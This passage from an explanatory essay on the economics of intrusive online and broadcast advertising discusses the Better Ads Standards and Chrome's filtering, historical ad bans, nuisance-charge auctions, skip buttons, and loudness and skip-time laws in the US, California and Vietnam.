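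Finally, rivals have to notice the breach. If they take m months, the firm that broke the agreement earns T for m months, and the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). For the insurer and the studio, the lowest δ that works rises from 0.33 to 0.58 if detection takes two months and to 0.91 if it takes a year. Online breaches are easy to miss because different users see different ads on the same page. A publisher may not know about its own breach. When Google warned New York's *Daily News* about its ads in 2017, an executive blamed an ad supplied by an outside technology firm, according to Digiday's *Google reveals sites with 'failing' ads, including Forbes, LA Times* (2017). Under a grim trigger, an accident like that would end the agreement for everyone.

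### What has worked on other commons

Some groups manage to share a resource for generations. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight conditions that the long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. It is clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local circumstances, and the people who live under them can help to change them. Monitors answer to the users or are users themselves. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes cheaply. The government lets the users organise. Large systems are built in layers from smaller ones.

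Unlike a grim trigger, the penalties Ostrom described fall only on the offender and may be very small for a first offence, so one mistake does not destroy the arrangement. The open web does poorly on her first condition, because anyone can set up a website and draw on the same users' patience.

### How the Coalition for Better Ads drew its line

The advertising industry's main attempt at an agreement began in September 2016, when 18 trade associations and companies launched the Coalition for Better Ads. Google, Facebook, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and *The Washington Post* were among its early members. They were worried about ad blocking and took it into account in their method for deciding which ads to rule out.

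Paid participants read articles on four simulated web pages, three with a different kind of ad each and one with no ads. They rated each page for annoyance and distraction and ranked the pages against each other, and the researchers combined the answers into one overall ranking. The researchers also measured how closely annoyance correlated with how likely people said they were to install an ad blocker, and used this to decide where in the ranking to draw the line.

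In research by the Coalition for Better Ads (2017), more than 25,000 people in North America and Europe rated 104 kinds of ad, 55 on desktop and 49 on mobile. Six desktop and twelve mobile kinds fell below the Coalition's threshold for acceptability. The Coalition grouped the six desktop kinds into four types: pop-ups, autoplaying video with sound, large sticky ads, and "prestitial" ads that make the user wait through a countdown before the page appears. It grouped the twelve mobile kinds into eight types, including flashing animation and pages where ads take up more than 30% of the height.

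This method protects users' willingness to browse without a blocker, which is the resource that publishers share. It protects users' comfort only as far as the two coincide, so an ad that irritates people without making them think of a blocker still counts as acceptable. The answers were also people's predictions about whether they would install a blocker, made after reading a few artificial pages, and they may behave differently after a month of real ones.

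The list has grown since. The Coalition extended it worldwide in 2019, after surveying 66,000 people, then added three formats for short videos in 2020 and four for mobile apps in 2021. In January 2026, after research with more than 55,000 people in six countries, it made the first substantive change to the web rules in nine years. On desktop, it ruled out pages with more than 50% ads, and pages with more than 30% if they also have a sticky video ad. On mobile, it ruled out video ads that detach from the article and follow the reader down the page, and sticky videos combined with a large ad in the text. These additions took effect in mid-May at the earliest. The list still had 23 entries in December 2026, according to *Better Ads Standardsとは？* (四谷, 2026), a guide for Japanese web marketers.

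The rules govern an ad's form, not its content, so a fake virus warning in a modest box complies. Publishers can also meet a precise rule without showing fewer ads. Density, for example, is the combined height of the ads in the main content divided by the height of that content. Five ads of 250 pixels in an article 4,000 pixels tall have a density of 31%, which exceeds the mobile limit. The publisher can remove an ad, or it can keep all five and pad the article to 5,000 pixels, which lowers the density to 25%.

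The rules on pop-ups also have a gap. In 2017 the Coalition set aside for later testing those that appear when a user starts to leave, or after 30 idle seconds on a page without video. Google still listed them as permitted in 2026. A pop-up interrupts less when the user is already leaving, but it still grabs attention.

### Chrome as the enforcer

A list of discouraged formats does not change anyone's payoffs. When the first standards appeared, Fortune (2017) quoted Matti Littunen of the research firm Enders Analysis, who pointed out that the industry had been discouraging these formats for years and that they were still common. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this result when there is no penalty for breaking a promise. The Coalition's own certification scheme is voluntary and charges a fee, and its public register of ad suppliers lists only four companies.

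Google provided the penalty through its Chrome browser, which carries most of the world's web traffic. AdExchanger's *Google Hopes Industry Ad Standards Will Quash Bad Ads And Blockers* reports that Google wanted the worst formats gone because they encouraged ad blocking, but did not want to decide alone which ads were unacceptable. The Coalition supplied the rules, and Chrome began enforcing them in North America and Europe on 15 February 2018.

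Google checks a sample of a site's pages and rates the site as passing, warning or failing. According to AdExchanger's *Day One*, a site failed at first if more than 7.5% of its page views included a banned format, and Google planned to lower this limit to 2.5% over time. A failing site gets at least 30 days' notice, and if it does nothing, Chrome removes all its ads, including the quiet ones. Chrome uses EasyList, the same public blocking list that Adblock Plus uses. A Chrome manager said it removes every ad because one piece of code often delivers several, which makes it hard to pick out the bad one, and because some rules apply to the total amount of advertising rather than to any single ad.

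Chrome's filtering costs a site much more than it gains by breaking the rules. In the example with 100 sites, a lone loud site earned $1,095 a month instead of $1,000. If half its visitors use Chrome, filtering costs it about $550 a month. A site that stayed loud all year would earn less than if it had stayed quiet if Chrome filtered it for just over two months. The threat of filtering is easier to believe than a threat of retaliation by the other 99 sites, because it doesn't require them to do anything.

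The arrangement meets some of Ostrom's conditions. The penalties are graduated, since a site caught for the first time can avoid any penalty by fixing its ads within the notice period. According to Google's *Ad experience reviews*, a site that fails its first re-check can ask for a second at once, and Chrome pauses any filtering while Google considers the request. After another failure, the site has to wait 30 days before asking again. However, a site that expects a warning before any penalty can run attention-grabbing ads until the warning comes.

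Publishers have less say than Ostrom would have wanted. Their trade associations belong to the Coalition, but Google interprets the rules and decides who has broken them. An executive at American Media, which published *Men's Fitness* and the *National Enquirer*, told Digiday that Google's reports did not always make clear what a site had done wrong.

Monitoring may soon depend less on Google's judgement. In September 2026, Google began publishing the average number of ads on screen, the share of the screen they fill, and the data and processing time they use. Shields (2026) reports in *Google debuts 'ad detection tool'* that the figures are meant for both buyers and sellers of ads. Advertisers' money encourages sites to break agreed limits, but with these figures advertisers could see the breaches and avoid crowded sites or pay them less.

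### Did websites become quieter because of the filter?

In January 2019, Google reported that two thirds of the publishers that had ever broken the standards were now in good standing, and that Chrome had filtered ads on fewer than 1% of the millions of sites Google had reviewed (Chromium Blog, *Building a Better World Wide Web*, 2019).

The second figure is almost no evidence of the filter's effect, because very few sites were failing beforehand. In June 2017, eight months before any filtering, Google had reviewed about 100,000 sites and flagged around 700. Half of those had a failing status, or roughly 0.35% of the total. Littunen could still be right that the formats were common, because Google counted sites, not visits, and the flagged sites included *Forbes* and the *Los Angeles Times* as well as many obscure ones.

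The two-thirds figure is more interesting but has no comparison group. Some sites would have dropped their pop-ups anyway, as fashions changed or advertisers complained. Others may have been so close to the 7.5% limit that they failed on one sample of pages and passed on the next without changing anything. Google could have compared regions, because until July 2019 Chrome filtered ads only in North America and Europe. If failing sites in Brazil or India had improved much more slowly over the same months, the filter would account for most of the improvement. The blog post does not include that comparison.

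Large publishers probably dropped the named formats because of Chrome's filter. By 12 February 2018, three days before it started, 42% of the sites in violation had already fixed their ads, as one would expect from publishers facing a deadline. Tronc, which owned several newspapers that violated the standards, told Digiday that it was changing its ads to meet them, and the American Media executive said that publishers had to comply. It is harder to say how much quieter their pages became overall, since publishers needed to replace the lost revenue and could do so with formats that were not on the list.

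The agreement was also supposed to reduce ad blocking, but the evidence that it did is weaker. In a later announcement, the Coalition for Better Ads credited better standards with a 15% fall in the use of blockers between 2017 and 2020. The Coalition gave no reason for ruling out other causes, and it was using the announcement to promote a new certification scheme. *Coalition for Better Ads announces Better Ads Standard for short-form video*, published in February 2020 by the British advertisers' trade body ISBA, mentioned only slower growth in ad blocking.

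The same announcement blamed a later rise in blocking on publishers that "pushed the envelope on ad types and volumes". If so, the shared resource recovered a little, and publishers began to overuse it again in ways the rules did not cover. The 2026 limits on ad density are an attempt to address this. They may come too late for many users, because blocking has spread from browsers to whole networks, and quieter pages cannot win back users who did not choose to block ads themselves. PPC Land cites the firm Ad-Shield, which said in July 2026 that more than half of blocked traffic came from network settings rather than users' own choices.

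### An enforcer that sells ads

Google earns most of its money from advertising, and from 2018 it could block other companies' ads, so a small publisher could reasonably suspect that the rules favored Google. Some members of the Coalition told *The Wall Street Journal* that the banned formats mostly did not apply to Google's own business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to the treatment of ads that play before YouTube videos. These ads start with sound and without a click, but the original research did not test them, and the rule against autoplaying video exempted them. Google also paid Adblock Plus to let its ads through.

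Google replied that it applied the standard evenly. Chrome removes ads sold through Google's own systems when they appear on a failing site, and Google said it would also review the display ads on YouTube's desktop site. MarTech's *Google Chrome’s filtering of ‘annoying’ ads will apply to sites worldwide* reports Google's other defence, that the filtering was meant to keep people from installing ad blockers.

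The first reply doesn't address the criticism, because a rule can treat all companies alike and still fall mainly on some of them. If one company sells mostly text ads beside search results, for example, a ban on pop-ups falls mainly on its competitors. The 2020 video standard partly met the criticism, but it covers only videos of eight minutes or less. It rules out ads that interrupt these videos, and opening ads longer than 31 seconds that viewers cannot skip within five seconds. Chrome began enforcing it in August 2020.

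The second reply is more convincing, and it depends on the conflict of interest that critics object to. Google sells ads on a large part of the web, so its position is much like that of someone who owns more than 20 of the 100 sites and does better with quiet ads. A browser maker with no advertising business would have had less reason to take on the work. In early 2019, Microsoft belonged to the Coalition but did not filter ads in its browsers, and Apple concentrated on limiting tracking.

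Critics also feared that small publishers would hand more of their ad sales to Google, hoping to avoid trouble. That would matter less if Google had less power over the rest of the ad trade. *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court in the American antitrust case has ordered Google to connect its exchange and its publisher software to a rival auction system, share data on bids, and accept a technical monitor for six years. These measures address how ads are auctioned, but not who should decide which ads a browser shows.

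### What cigarette companies gained from silence

An act of Congress took cigarette commercials off American radio and television on 2 January 1971. People often cite the ban as an escape from a prisoner's dilemma. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior In The Cigarette Industry*, a 1999 study, gives good support to one part of that story. It found no significant effect of advertising on the demand for cigarettes, before or after the ban. If ads mainly moved smokers from one brand to another, the companies as a group could have done without them.

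The cigarette companies moved some of their television advertising money to print. *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* found that total spending on cigarette advertising dropped sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In its model, 74% of the rise comes from the way competition between the companies developed over time, and 26% from learning, presumably about how to advertise without television. The MediaPost columnist's figures, in which spending fell and profits held steady, therefore describe at most a short pause in the competition.

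Researchers disagree about whether the ban made the companies more valuable. In *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, Lamdin (1999) used an event study to check whether their share prices moved unusually when investors learned of the ban. The results conflicted with those of an earlier study.

Even if the companies did gain, lower spending need not be the reason. The 1999 study found that advertising had stimulated competition between them before the ban, and *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck more closely to their usual brands afterwards. That would have helped established firms, although the 1986 study also found that demand became more sensitive to price. The companies also benefited because anti-smoking ads disappeared from the air at the same time, as a 1979 Cato Institute article noted. It called the ban a neat example of an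 industry using regulation for its own purposes.

An earlier episode looks more like a real dilemma. In the early 1950s, cigarette brands competed by suggesting that their rivals were worse for smokers' health. A former economist at the Federal Trade Commission, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that such claims helped small firms compete, even though they could badly damage the whole industry. *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* found that this "fear advertising" lowered the companies' share values in 1953–54, and that they recovered when it stopped, to the advantage of the large firms. The end of the fear ads coincided with federal guidelines against them. The companies were better off, but smokers heard less about the danger of smoking, so an agreement that helps advertisers out of a dilemma can be bad for the people who see the ads.

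### When a pact for quiet raises prices

From the 1950s, American television stations could voluntarily join a code that limited the minutes of commercials in each hour and the number of interruptions. The National Association of Broadcasters, their trade body, ran the code, and a station that broke it risked little more than losing the right to display the code's seal.

The Justice Department sued in 1979, arguing that the code kept advertising time scarce and therefore expensive. In *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982), a federal court struck down a rule that barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in one short commercial, because it made them buy more time than they needed. The association abandoned the code and settled, so the legality of the limits on minutes never went to trial. The code no longer met Ostrom's condition that the government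 let users make their own rules.

The government's suspicion was reasonable, because an agreement to show fewer ads also raises their price. Suppose every station in a city shows 12 commercials an hour at $100 each, and they all agree to show eight. Advertisers compete for the remaining places, which raises the price to $170. Each station now earns $1,360 an hour instead of $1,200. Viewers get fewer interruptions, while advertisers get a third fewer commercials and pay 70% more for each. Stations could sign this same agreement whether they cared only about viewers or only about money.

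The effect of a pact to show fewer ads depends on whether viewers were already missing many of them. In the earlier example of five congested websites, the user noticed ten ads whether the sites showed 40 or 20. A pact to show 20 would raise the price of a noticed ad from 8 to 10 cents, and the ten noticed ads would come from advertisers with more to gain. Where viewers notice every ad, a pact reduces the number of messages that reach them. A court would need to know which situation applied, and the stations would have a strong incentive to claim that viewers were overwhelmed.

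The Better Ads Standards carry less of this risk, since most of them rule out a format and leave publishers free to sell as many other ads as they like. The limits on density are closest to the old code because they restrict quantity. But while the broadcasters wrote their code without advertisers, the Coalition includes large advertisers as well as publishers, and those advertisers have good reason to resist any rule that mainly makes ads more expensive.

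## Can charges or laws make quieter ads pay?

A charge or a law can change advertisers' payoffs so that they don't need to trust one another to choose quiet ads. In the two-advertiser market, the insurer and the film studio each gained 10 by going loud, whatever the other did, so any charge above 10 for a loud ad would make quiet the dominant strategy. But someone has to measure loudness to set the charge, and advertisers may switch to a kind of loudness that the charge or law does not cover.

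### An auction that charges for annoyance

An ordinary auction gives ad space to the highest bidder, even if the ad drives users away. In 2008, Abrams and Schwarz proposed an auction that also counts the future revenue a platform loses when an ad annoys its users. The auction imposes a Pigouvian charge, which equals the harm an action does to others. Stourm and Bax (2017), in *Incorporating Hidden Costs of Annoying Ads in Display Auctions*, asked when advertisers would gain from this auction too.

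The platform subtracts each ad's nuisance cost from its bid and gives the space to the ad with the highest adjusted bid. The winner pays its own nuisance cost plus the runner-up's adjusted bid. The table shows two ads competing for a thousand impressions.

| | Loud ad | Quiet ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Bid** | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| **Nuisance cost** | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| **Adjusted bid** | $2.00 | $3.50 |

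The quiet ad wins, and its advertiser pays $2.50 ($2.00 + $0.50) and makes a profit of $1.50. In an ordinary second-price auction, the loud ad would win, and its advertiser would pay $4 and make a profit of $1. The platform also does better with the charge, netting $2 after the quiet ad's nuisance cost, compared with $1 after the loud ad's.

The charge rewards an advertiser for making its ad less annoying. Suppose the loud advertiser also has a quieter version of its ad, which is worth $4.50 to it and has a nuisance cost of 40 cents. In an ordinary auction, the advertiser would enter the loud version. With the charge, the quieter version has an adjusted bid of $4.10, so the advertiser wins with it, pays $3.90 and makes a profit of 60 cents.

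Most platforms prohibit certain ads instead. Stourm and Bax argue that if annoying ads work better, advertisers will make them as annoying as the rules allow. They cite a study of Yahoo's mobile news stream in which very offensive ads were most common in the quarter of ads with the highest click-through rates.

A platform may still hesitate to adopt the charge, because at first it collects $2.50 instead of $4. The benefit comes later, as fewer users leave, so a two-week test could easily miss it.

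### When advertisers gain from the charge

The winning advertiser's profit is the gap between the two highest adjusted bids. The charge narrows this gap if an ad's nuisance cost rises in proportion to its value. For example, if the nuisance cost is half of each bid, bids of $5 and $4 become adjusted bids of $2.50 and $2. The same advertiser wins but pays $4.50 instead of $4, so its profit falls from $1 to 50 cents.

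Advertisers can gain if some ads are more annoying than others for reasons unrelated to their value, such as ugly pictures or confusing text. Adjusted bids may then vary more than the original bids, which tends to widen the gap between the top two. In Stourm and Bax's example with ten advertisers, the winner's profit rises from 0.47 to 0.75. The new winner made only the sixth-highest bid, but the auction gave it a small credit because its ad was pleasant enough to increase visits slightly.

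The charge also benefits advertisers as a group only if enough of them compete. With only a few bidders, every ad's nuisance cost may exceed its bid, and then the space stays empty and no advertiser makes a profit. In another of Stourm and Bax's examples, only about 16% of ads are worth more than the nuisance they cause, and they estimate that about 12 advertisers must bid before the group benefits. If half of the ads are worth more than their nuisance cost, three advertisers are enough.

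In a sample of about 83,500 auctions on Microsoft's ad exchange, the average auction had six bidders and none had more than 15. Stourm and Bax therefore recommend the charge for ad space that consistently attracts many bidders. Advertisers with loud ads could then move to less popular sites without the charge.

### Harm that the platform does not count

A platform's charge covers only the harm to that platform. In the example with 100 websites, a site earned an extra $100 from loud ads and caused $500 of losses through ad blocking, but bore only $5 of those losses itself. If it charged its advertisers for its own loss, they would pay $5 and still find the loud ads worthwhile. A company that owned many of the sites would set a higher charge. The charge also leaves out the attention that rival advertisers lose, and any annoyance that doesn't drive users away.

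The quality scores in Google's and Meta's ad auctions work similarly, since an ad with a low score has to bid more to win. But a quality score may not equal the harm an ad does, and advertisers may be unable to check the score. Stourm and Bax assume that the platform and the advertiser both know the nuisance cost. In the example with two ads, a platform that overstated the quiet ad's nuisance cost by $1 would still give that ad the space, but would collect $3.50 instead of $2.50.

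A government could impose the same charge on every site, but a charge per ad can also increase waste. In Jinushi's market with 60 rich and 40 poor advertisers, the higher cost of sending an ad drove out the poor ones. The number of wasted ads, which the user missed or had already seen, fell from about 83 to 62. But repeated ads took up more of the user's attention, so total waste falls only if a unit of attention is worth less than about 1.2 times the original cost of sending an ad.

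Jinushi concludes that ordinary price increases cannot always eliminate congestion. This inefficiency may help explain why the ad industry has developed formats that give users a more active role, such as skippable ads.

### How a skip button changes the payoffs

An unskippable 30-second video ad makes viewers wait 30 seconds, however dull it is. If they can skip after five seconds, the advertiser has to make the ad interesting enough that they choose to watch the other 25.

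*The Consumption of Advertising in the Digital Age* (Dukes and Liu, 2023) models a viewer who sees the opening of an ad and then decides whether to watch the rest. The ad contains information about the brand and the product, and the viewer benefits only if both suit them. The advertiser chooses which information to show first and how much to spend on entertainment, such as jokes or music.

One strategy is to open the ad with either the product or the brand, whichever is less likely to appeal to viewers. Suppose one viewer in five wants a new phone and three in five like the company that makes it. If the ad opens with the phone, few viewers will be interested, but each of them has a three-in-five chance of liking the brand too, which is a good reason to keep watching. If it opens with the brand, more viewers will be interested, but only one in five of them will want the phone.

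The other strategy is to show the brand immediately, so that even viewers who skip the ad see it. Platforms often charge advertisers less when a viewer skips, which makes this a cheap way to become better known. Google and Facebook advise advertisers to name the brand at the start of a video.

A skip button therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better ads. Dukes and Liu find that advertisers spend less on making ads entertaining when viewers can skip them, because the spending brings a smaller return. Advertisers might also put more noise and movement into the first five seconds. Dukes and Liu's model can't be used to test this, because it has only one advertiser and so no competition.

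Dukes and Liu cite a 2012 study by Pashkevich and colleagues, which found that viewers preferred ads they could skip and that those who didn't skip were more engaged. Part of that engagement may be because people who were already interested had less reason to skip.

### Laws against loud commercials

In the United States, the CALM Act of 2010 limits the volume of television commercials. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, enforces it. According to PolicyRisk's *FCC Asks*, the rules took effect on 13 December 2012 and require a commercial to be no louder on average than the programme around it. They apply to television stations and to cable and satellite companies, and a pattern of complaints can oblige a company to check its commercials.

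A limit on average loudness lets advertisers make part of a commercial louder than the programme. For example, the first five seconds of a 30-second commercial could have three times the programme's sound power if the other 25 seconds had 60% of it. Silent passages used to allow even more noise elsewhere. In *Algorithms will start hunting down extra-loud TV commercials next year*, Kastrenakes describes how the FCC changed its method to leave them out of the average.

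That change does not prevent a loud opening followed by quieter speech. The Hearing Loss Association of America complained in 2025 that such commercials could be "jarring and unpleasant" even if they met the standard, according to Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules* (2025).

Complaints to the FCC fell significantly in the first years of the rules, according to TV Technology's *FCC Explores Updates to CALM Act Rules*. They have since risen, from about 750 in 2022 to 825 in 2023 and at least 1,700 in 2024, according to techxpgaming's *Commercials are still too loud, say “thousands” of recent FCC complaints* (2025), a repost of an Ars Technica article. The early drop suggests that the law worked, but complaints are a poor measure of how loud ads are. People may complain more after news coverage reminds them that they can, and some may blame television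 for an ad they heard on a streaming service.

The National Association of Broadcasters took advantage of this uncertainty when the FCC reopened the subject in 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported that the association blamed streaming services for the loud ads and argued that television stations needed no new rules. The CALM Act does not cover streaming services, and the FCC's 2025 notice proposed no specific rules for them.

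California has since extended the limit to streaming. SB 576, which took effect on 1 July 2026, forbids video streaming services from playing commercials louder than the programmes they accompany, according to LAist's *All-gender bathrooms, ‘use-by’ dates, loud ads* (2026). The law doesn't specify who enforces it. PPC Land's *California mandates volume control for streaming service advertisements* says enforcement would usually fall to the state's attorney general or to district attorneys, and viewers cannot sue under the law. Because the law follows the FCC's standard, advertisers can presumably still open an ad loudly.

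The law also leaves out videos made by ordinary users, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Industry groups opposed the law, arguing that streaming services were already working on the problem and had to handle many kinds of device. When the law was about to take effect, the services had not explained how they would comply, according to Сизов (2026) in *Закон Каліфорнії, що спрямований проти гучної потокової реклами, набуває чинності*. It is therefore too early to say how much quieter their ads have become. On 28 September 2026, California's governor signed another law, SB 96, extending the limit to podcasts and music streaming, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

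### Vietnam's five-second limit

Since 15 February 2026, online platforms in Vietnam have had to let viewers skip a video or animated ad after at most five seconds and close a still ad immediately. Dy Tung (2026), in *Vietnam sets 5-second limit on online video ads starting mid-February*, reports that some unskippable ads had previously run for seven to 30 seconds.

The same decree bans fake close buttons and ads that take several steps to close. Platforms must remove illegal ads within 24 hours of a request and keep ad records for three years, according to Andersen in Vietnam (2026). The culture ministry and other authorities enforce the rules and can block ads by technical means (Carmona, 2026, *Vietnam to enforce stricter online ad rules, including 5-second skip limit*).

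The limit seems to have worked less well on smart televisions than on other devices. In late June, Tuoi Tre News' *YouTube smart TV ads in Vietnam appear to exceed 5-second skip limit* (2026) found that YouTube's skip button generally appeared in time on phones, tablets and computers, but some smart TV users said they had to wait 10, 20 or even 30 seconds. The article relies on viewers' accounts, so it doesn't show how common the long waits were.

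Some of these waits may have been several short ads in a row. Six five-second ads keep a viewer waiting for 30 seconds, though each is within the limit. A retailer's marketing director also told the newspaper that advertisers should put their main offer in the first three to five seconds, which is what Dukes and Liu's model predicts advertisers will do when they mainly want to be remembered.

The fines are small for a large platform. Since 15 May, an organisation that shows an ad without a clear way to dismiss it has faced a fine of about $2,300 to $3,000, or up to twice that in Hanoi. At $4 per thousand impressions, a platform earns $3,000 from 750,000 impressions. The fine will therefore deter a large platform only if the authorities impose it repeatedly or also block the ads.

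The European Union has a broader rule, Article 25 of its Digital Services Act, which since February 2024 has forbidden online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. National authorities enforce the act, and the European Commission supervises the largest platforms. A disguised close button might break Article 25, but a loud ad with an obvious close button probably would not. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative design more generally.

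### Should a regulator use a charge, a cap or a ban?

A regulator could charge for the harm an ad does, cap a quantity such as volume or waiting time, or ban a format such as the pop-up. A charge is the hardest to set because the regulator must know the nuisance cost of each ad in money. Goldstein and colleagues needed more than a thousand people to estimate this cost for a small group of annoying ads. A platform with millions of ads would have to predict it for each one from the ad's features and users' reactions. Jinushi's method, which raises the cost of all ads and then gradually lowers it, requires less information. The regulator only has to observe the total number of ads and know how many a user can take in. But the method addresses only congestion, so it doesn't account for how annoying a particular ad is.

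Caps are easier to enforce than bans. Regulators can measure a commercial's average volume and time how long a skip button takes to appear. A ban requires a definition of the format, which is simple for pop-ups but harder for large sticky ads, because someone has to decide what counts as large.

Advertisers can evade a cap or a ban by grabbing attention in another way. Suppose an advertiser gains 10 more from an ad with sound than from a quiet ad, and 8 more from a flashing ad, whatever its rival does. If the regulator bans sound, every advertiser will switch to flashing ads, and they will still be in a prisoner's dilemma. To prevent this, the ban has to cover every format that is more profitable than a quiet ad.

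A charge based on how much an ad annoys users would cover new formats automatically if the regulator could measure the annoyance immediately. But a regulator that predicts annoyance from past ads may miss a new kind until users have started to leave. A simple charge per ad is much easier to evade, because the advertiser can send fewer ads and make each one louder.

Any of the three may reduce publishers' revenue. Suppose a video site sells unskippable 30-second ads at a CPM of $10 and skippable ones at $7. A five-second limit would cut its ad revenue by 30% unless it showed more ads, and it would need about 43% more to make up the loss. A viewer who used to see ten ads would then see about 14. If they skipped each one after five seconds, they would spend about 70 seconds on ads instead of 300, but the ads would interrupt them more often. The site could instead raise its subscription price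 or spend less on content, which would also pass some of the loss on to viewers.

A government may accept this cost more easily when it falls mostly on foreign companies. In Vietnam, foreign platforms account for 70–75% of the digital ad market, according to VietNamNet's *Cross-border platforms dominate up to 75% of Vietnam’s digital ad market*. Local publishers that rely on the same formats also lose revenue, and they may have smaller reserves.

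Unlike a cap or a ban, a charge raises money that could compensate publishers. If the platform sets the charge, as in Stourm and Bax's auction, it keeps the money. A government that taxed loud ads could return the revenue to publishers, but it would have to base each publisher's share on audience size or some other measure unrelated to loudness. If each publisher got back the tax on its own loud ads, it could pass the refund on to its advertisers as a discount, and the tax would no longer discourage loud ads.
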